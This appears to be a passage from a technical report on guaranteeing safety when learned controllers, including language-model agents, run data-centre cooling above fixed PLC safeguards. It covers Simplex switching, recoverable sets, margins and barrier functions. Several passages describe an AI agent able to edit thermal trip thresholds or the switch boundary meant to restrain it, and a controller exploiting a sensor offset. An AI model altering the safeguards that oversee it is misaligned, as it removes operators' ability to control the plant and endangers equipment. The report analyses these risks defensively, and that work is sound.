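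Designers can train a neural network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way that labels 85% of test images correctly. A leading tool could prove that no tiny change to the pixels would alter a correct label for only 60% of the images, and it ran out of time on 14%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The verification tools also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and another tool had 955, partly because of a late programming mistake. Rounding also causes problems, because many tools assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers when they run networks. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program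 can check.

These methods fall far short of verifying language models. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads) has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every input, so any practical proof needs a restricted set of inputs with a useful structure. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. These limits do not cover what the whole model might write, let alone what a current model might do with access to a building's controls.

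### What cheaper proofs change

Proving properties of ordinary software now takes much less work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, once took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program called Rocq checks every step.

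Claude turned existing tests, which feed a library many random inputs, into mathematical statements about all inputs that meet stated conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, and that the work exposed bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. One bug appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. The proofs guarantee only particular properties of single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment, so the libraries may still have other bugs.

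The control logic of a flow trip in a PLC is short enough that model checkers could already verify it. Proofs that take less work could help more with the surrounding software, because a fault in the code that handles network messages can stop a correct trip program from running. Claude's proofs are about compiled machine code, so the same approach could in principle cover errors from a manufacturer's compiler and blocks whose code it keeps secret. But PLC firmware usually runs several tasks at once, and a trip has to act in time. A proof that a program never crashes does not show that its tasks work together correctly or that it meets its deadlines.

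Someone still has to write down what the program should do. Metz makes this point in *Cyber Defence* about the companies now building such tools, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, but the flow trip example supports their argument, because a trip with a one-second delay could pass every proof and still shut down the site after a voltage dip.

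Making proofs easier to produce also weakens one argument for short programs. A long program with a checked proof may deserve more trust than a short one that people have only read. The requirement used in the proof still has to be short enough for engineers to judge whether it is right.

Learned controllers benefit less from formal proof. A proof that the software running a neural network never corrupts its memory doesn't show whether the network's commands are sensible. AI may speed up the development of tools that verify neural networks. Two researchers used Claude to write one in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition, settling only 56 fewer problems than the winner. But it is still hard to state what counts as a correct response, especially for a language-model agent with a broad task. Where an engineer can state a requirement precisely, such as "never command less than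 250 litres a minute while the rack has power", a PLC can enforce it directly, whichever network is giving the commands.

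## What can be guaranteed when a learned controller runs above a fixed layer

Some operators already let a learned controller choose cooling targets while fixed controls limit what it can command. The guarantees depend on which safeguards would still work if the learned model were wrong.

### Google's cooling controller

Google started in 2016 with a system that only made recommendations, which staff carried out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the newer system sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system chooses the combination that should use the least energy within its safety constraints and sends it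 to the site, where the local control system checks it again before carrying it out.

The energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Google compared the plant with its own past performance, so other changes at the sites may explain part of the improvement.

The system has eight safeguards. Gamble and Gao describe most of them in a single line each, so sorting them takes some judgement.

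| Safeguard | Relies on the learned model? | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding actions with low confidence | Yes | Confidence estimates that hold in unusual conditions |
| Checking each action in the cloud and again on site | In the cloud, partly; on site, no | Correct limits in the local control system |
| Monitoring for violated constraints | No | Accurate sensors |
| Automatic change to a neutral state after a violation | No | A neutral state that suits the fault |
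| Smooth transfer between controllers | No | Enough time for a gradual change |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | No | A rule for what the site does if the link fails |
| Fixed rules as a backup | No | Equipment that still responds to them |
| Human override | No | Someone who notices in time |

Most of the safeguards on the list would therefore still work if the model were bad. But the automatic change to a neutral state happens only after a violation, so it protects the equipment only if the constraints are stricter than the equipment's real limits. Google also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

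### Other controllers tested in real buildings

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) covers a different part of Google's cooling, the fans and water valves of the air handlers. For three hours the controller varied these at random, within fixed ranges based on past operation and with a limit on the size of each change. It then fitted a linear model that predicts each reading as a weighted sum of recent nearby readings and commands. Every 30 seconds it used the model to plan ahead and carried out only the first step of the plan.

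The controller cut the cost of cooling the server floor by 6% when it had the same kind of temperature target as the existing PID loops, and by about 9% when it directly controlled the temperature in front of the servers. The PID loops were still cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. A second model was trained on 56 times as much data, from a week of ordinary operation, but cooling cost about 7% more with it than with the first model because the PID loops had hardly varied the conditions that week. The fixed ranges and step limits applied with either model.

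*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a learned controller at two commercial sites. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the learned controller and the building's ordinary rules. The learned controller saved 13% of energy at a mixed-use building and 9% at a university's chiller plant. Its algorithm resembles the one Google used in its data centres. That system learned its behaviour from data, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a clearer primary source.

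The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations of actions, all of which were certain to meet the 59 action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted how each combination would affect the 24 readings. The controller discarded a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation crossed a limit. If prediction errors follow a normal curve and the spread between the networks measures them correctly, an action that only just passes this test still breaks the limit 16% of the time. Ten networks trained on the same records can also make the same mistake, which makes the spread too small. In the tests, the controller met the limits on readings about as often as the ordinary rules did.

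One energy-saving behaviour also shows how a learned controller can depend on a faulty sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to 45 °F. This was harmless if the main sensor was right, but if the chiller's sensor was right, the water was 2 °F too warm and a check that read only the main sensor would not have detected the problem.

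The fallback did not depend on the model. The building management system accepted the controller's commands only after an operator had flipped a switch. If the controller exceeded a limit by too much or produced no command, the system returned to the ordinary rules until an operator flipped the switch again.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller for over 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. It learned from 15 to 20 months of past records, without a simulator. The operator let it run four air-cooling units in each room at first, then six, then all of them. It made the units 14–21% more energy-efficient, and the air temperature in front of the servers never exceeded its limit. The gain is small relative to the servers' own consumption. In one room, the units'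 energy use fell from 6.0% of the servers' energy use to 4.9%.

This controller sets the units' fan speeds and valve openings directly, and its training treats high temperatures only as a penalty to weigh against energy use. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may not be enough in some conditions. On a small test rig, two other learned methods used less energy but controlled temperature poorly. By the formula t ≈ 3 / r, the 2,000 hours give 95% confidence only that violations happen less than about once every four weeks in similar conditions.

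The controller would have been too slow to handle an emergency anyway. To avoid abrupt changes, it sends the average of the model's latest five outputs, which are five minutes apart. If the model suddenly called for 100% fan speed after a period at 50%, the fans would go to 60% at first and reach 100% only after 20 minutes.

### Learned control of liquid cooling

Liquid cooling leaves less time to correct mistakes. In simulations, *LC-Opt* (2025) compared learned controllers with fixed rules from an ASHRAE guideline. One learned controller used 13% less power to cool the servers but kept temperatures in the ideal range only 65% of the time, against 77% for the fixed rules. When it could also adjust the valves, it matched the fixed rules on temperature and used 10% less power, so the energy figures alone would favour the version that controlled temperature less well.

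Phaidra (2026), whose co-founder previously led Google's work on AI cooling control, sells an agent that sets temperature targets for CDUs. The agent reads the racks' electrical power, which rises before the coolant warms. The company says this cuts the response delay from 3–5 minutes to under ten seconds. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* reports that temperature spikes fell from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C. The cloud company CoreWeave took part in the tests and is extending the agent across its liquid-cooled sites. Zawya's *UAE Ministry of Energy and Infrastructure, Khazna, and Agility announce pilot* reports plans for a trial in the United Arab Emirates.

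These are the seller's figures, and the comparison was with PID loops that respond only after the coolant warms. A fixed formula could also use rack power to predict the warming, by dividing power by flow. The tests are therefore better evidence for using rack power as an early signal than for using a learned controller.

Phaidra also promotes the agent as a way to run warmer coolant, which would use up some of the safety margin. Suppose an operator relies on the smaller spikes to raise the coolant temperature by 5 °C. If the agent then fails, the spikes return to their old size and peak 5 °C closer to the temperature limit. For a rack whose coolant warms at 0.3 °C a second, the fixed protection would have about 17 seconds less to act.

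Language-model agents are at an earlier stage. Supermicro's *Multi-Agent AI Solution Using AMD ROCm* (2026) describes agents that use Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, to diagnose cooling faults. The agents can change pump and fan speeds, cap the servers' power and order an emergency shutdown. The developers tested them on 1,000 simulated servers, and operators can run them in a "shadow" mode before giving them control of real pumps.

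According to the brief, the agents will make decisions in under a second. But a model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second takes four seconds, and by then a chip without coolant flow may already be throttling. When the coolant's additives degrade, the agents also adjust thermal thresholds until someone can service the coolant. If those thresholds include trip settings, a language model can change the protection that should restrain it, which conflicts with CISA's advice to keep such models out of safety decisions.

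*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Any guarantee therefore has to come from the fixed controls beneath the learned controller.

### The Simplex architecture and the recoverable set

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general way to get such a guarantee, called the Simplex architecture. It has an untrusted controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a trusted baseline controller simple enough to verify, and a switch that decides which one commands the plant. Google's cooling system has a similar structure, with the cloud model as the untrusted controller and the on-site rules as the baseline. Gamble and Gao do not report how Google calculated when the switch must act, which is the central question in Simplex.

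The switch to the fixed control must happen before the plant reaches its limit, because the fixed control needs time to take effect. Suppose coolant must stay below 60 °C and is now at 58 °C. If it keeps warming by 0.3 K a second for the ten seconds the fixed control needs to stop the rise, it will reach 61 °C. Switching at 58 °C is therefore too late, even though the coolant is still within its limit.

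The recoverable set, R, contains every state from which the fixed control, if it took over, would keep the plant within its limits from then on, under every load and disturbance the engineers have allowed for. A state here covers everything that affects what happens next, including temperatures, pump speeds and the fixed control's own timers and stored values.

Suppose the plant starts in R, and the switch always hands control to the fixed control before the state leaves R. The plant then never exceeds its limits:

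1. While the learned controller is in charge, the state is in R. Every state in R is within the limits, by definition.
2. When the switch acts, the state is still in R, so the fixed control keeps the plant within its limits from then on.
3. Every state the plant passes through under the fixed control is also in R, because the fixed control only has to continue from there. The switch can therefore hand control back, and step 1 applies again.

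The proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands. It holds for a neural network, a language-model agent or an intruder who has taken over either, as long as each can affect the plant only through commands that the switch can block.

Calculating all of R can be very difficult. Engineers can use a smaller set instead if they can show that the fixed control never lets the state leave it, but the switch will then act earlier than necessary.

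### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because its assumptions carry most of the difficulty. Each can be false in a real plant:

- **The sensors are accurate.** Any possible error has to be added to the margin. With a disagreement like the one between the two chiller sensors, the switch would have to act 1.1 °C earlier.
- **The delay has a known maximum.** An average is not enough. If a network usually delivers a message in a tenth of a second but can stall for a minute, engineers have to allow for the minute.
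- **The fixed control has enough cooling capacity.** If a chiller fails, R shrinks immediately, and a switch that still uses the old boundary will act too late.
- **The model of the plant is correct.** A denser rack can make an old model wrong, and so can weather, leaks or sudden loads outside the range the engineers allowed for.
- **The switch and the fixed control are independent of the learned controller.** In Amazon's Tokyo failure, the switch to maximum cooling depended on PLCs that had frozen along with the central system.

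The last assumption also covers power supplies, sensors and login credentials. If an agent can edit the boundary stored in the switch, the proof does not apply, even if the agent never sends the pumps a bad command.

### How much margin the switch needs

For a single temperature, the boundary of R can be a simple threshold. After the temperature crosses it, it can go on rising until the extra cooling arrives. The threshold therefore has to be below the limit by at least

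margin = worst rate of rise × total delay.

Suppose a sensor takes 10 seconds to register the change, the switch needs 5 seconds to confirm it, a valve takes 20 seconds to open, and colder water takes another 30 seconds to reach the racks, for a total delay of 65 seconds. A 1 MW load warms a loop holding about five tonnes of water by 0.05 K a second if nothing removes the heat, so the margin has to be 0.05 × 65 = 3.25 K. Most large loops have room for that margin.

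For the 120 kW rack with 100 kg of coolant, the coolant warms by 0.3 K a second and the margin becomes 19.5 K. If the limit is 60 °C, the switch has to act at 40.5 °C. But the newest racks can receive coolant at 45 °C. The plant would then be outside the recoverable set even in normal operation, and the fixed layer would never hand control to the learned controller.

| Loop | Worst rate of rise | Margin for a 5 s delay | Margin for a 65 s delay | Margin for a 300 s delay |
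|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW with 5 tonnes of water | 0.05 K/s | 0.25 K | 3.25 K | 15 K |
| 120 kW rack with 100 kg of coolant | 0.3 K/s | 1.5 K | 19.5 K | 90 K |
| 330 kW rack with 100 kg of coolant | 0.8 K/s | 4 K | 52 K | 240 K |

The last column is for the five-minute cycle that Google, Luo and colleagues, and Zhan and colleagues used. A safeguard that runs only once per cycle cannot protect a dense rack, however carefully programmed. It might protect a large water loop, but only if the coolant is much colder than the limit.

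A faster switch helps, but it is simpler to set a minimum speed in the pump drive. The learned controller can then waste energy or cause some throttling, but it can't stop the flow. This limit adds no delay because the drive never carries out a command to run slower. A fixed upper limit on the coolant's supply temperature protects against the controller's other dangerous error, letting the coolant get too warm.

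Neither limit helps if the pump fails, so the flow trip from the previous section has to cut the rack's power. A 1 kW chip warms by about 7.5 K in the 1.5 seconds this takes, roughly half of the 15–20 K it can warm before throttling.

### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex takes control away from the learned controller entirely, whereas a shield checks each command and replaces only the unsafe ones. If the learned controller sets pump speed to 30% when the safe minimum is 60%, the shield sends 60% to the pump and leaves the controller's safe commands unchanged. Luo and colleagues' controller filters its actions in a similar way, but part of the filter uses neural networks to predict sensor readings, and that part is only as reliable as the networks. To give a guarantee, a shield needs a verified model of the plant.

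A control barrier function is a formula for how close the plant is to its limit, combined with a rule for how fast the plant may approach it. For coolant, the formula can be the remaining margin, h = limit − temperature. The temperature may then rise by no more than α × h per second, where α is a constant that an engineer chooses. The permitted rate shrinks with the margin, so a margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, which is always above zero.

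For the 120 kW rack, let α be 0.02 per second and the limit 60 °C. At 50 °C the coolant is allowed to warm by at most 0.2 K per second. Its heat capacity is 400 kJ/K, so it absorbs 80 kW at that rate, and the cooling system has to remove at least the remaining 40 kW. At 59 °C the coolant can absorb only 8 kW, so the system has to remove at least 112 kW. The learned controller can choose any flow that removes at least the minimum.

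This works only if the rack's power, the flow and the heat capacity are known and the pump responds quickly. With a long delay, the rule has to use the temperature the coolant could reach by the time the pump responds, which requires the margin calculation again.

Researchers have tried related methods on data-centre cooling. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites a shielding method and a controller based on Lyapunov functions. These functions measure how far a system is from its target, and engineers use them to prove that the system moves back towards it.

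### Logical, physical and probabilistic guarantees

A cooling system can be "guaranteed safe" in more than one sense. A logical guarantee means that a given input always produces a given command. For example, if an agent asks for coolant at 70 °C, the PLC sets the target to 50 °C. Engineers can prove this by testing every case or by using a model checker, and it holds as long as the hardware runs the program correctly. The proof doesn't show that the coolant stays at 50 °C, since a pump may have failed. Luo and colleagues had this kind of guarantee for their 59 limits on actions but not for their 24 limits on readings.

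A physical guarantee is about the plant itself, such as "the coolant stays below 60 °C". The recoverable-set proof provides one only while all its assumptions are true. A statement of the guarantee should therefore include the largest load, longest delay, sensor error and cooling capacity that the engineers assumed.

A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of failure, for example by showing that a flow trip fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. It can be combined with a physical guarantee. If the physical proof is correct, the temperature can exceed its limit only when at least one of the proof's assumptions is false, so the chance of exceeding the limit is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption is false. With five assumptions, each false in one emergency in 1,000, that chance is at most one in 200. This bound holds even if the failures have a common cause.

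Nobody has a measured failure rate for the assumption that the model of the plant is correct, so a single overall probability usually includes at least one figure that is an engineer's judgement.

None of the three kinds of guarantee protects against a wrong requirement. A system can be proved to keep the coolant below 60 °C while a voltage regulator with no cold plate overheats. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but struggled to list them all in advance. They had to correct their list of limits during the experiments, because some combinations left the controller with no permitted action and other limits ruled out actions routinely taken under the ordinary rules. Limits that are too strict are noticeable because the controller gets stuck or performs worse than expected, but a missing limit may go unnoticed until something overheats.

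The guarantees also don't ensure that the computers keep running. A fixed layer satisfies the physical guarantee even if it cuts the power every time the coolant gets warm. A faulty learned controller could push the plant to the edge of the recoverable set every hour and ruin a training run without breaking a limit.

### What constant overriding costs

Every override also uses up some of the energy the learned controller was meant to save. Suppose it reduces cooling energy by 15% compared with the ordinary rules, and the switch responds to trouble by ordering maximum cooling, which uses twice as much energy as the ordinary rules. If the switch is in control for a fraction f of the time, the average energy use is

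0.85 × (1 − f) + 2 × f

times that of the ordinary rules. The saving disappears when f reaches 0.13, or about three hours a day.

Short overrides can easily add up to this much. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, chillers could start and stop at most once every two hours, to avoid wear. If this makes each override last two hours, two a day make the plant use 4% more energy than it would without a learned controller.

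The fallback can have two stages. A first threshold, well inside the recoverable set, can return the plant to its ordinary rules, and a second one near the edge can trigger maximum cooling. If both overrides in the example stopped at the first threshold, the site would still save 12.5%. The ordinary rules need time to work, so this arrangement suits large water loops better than dense racks, which may have room for only one threshold.
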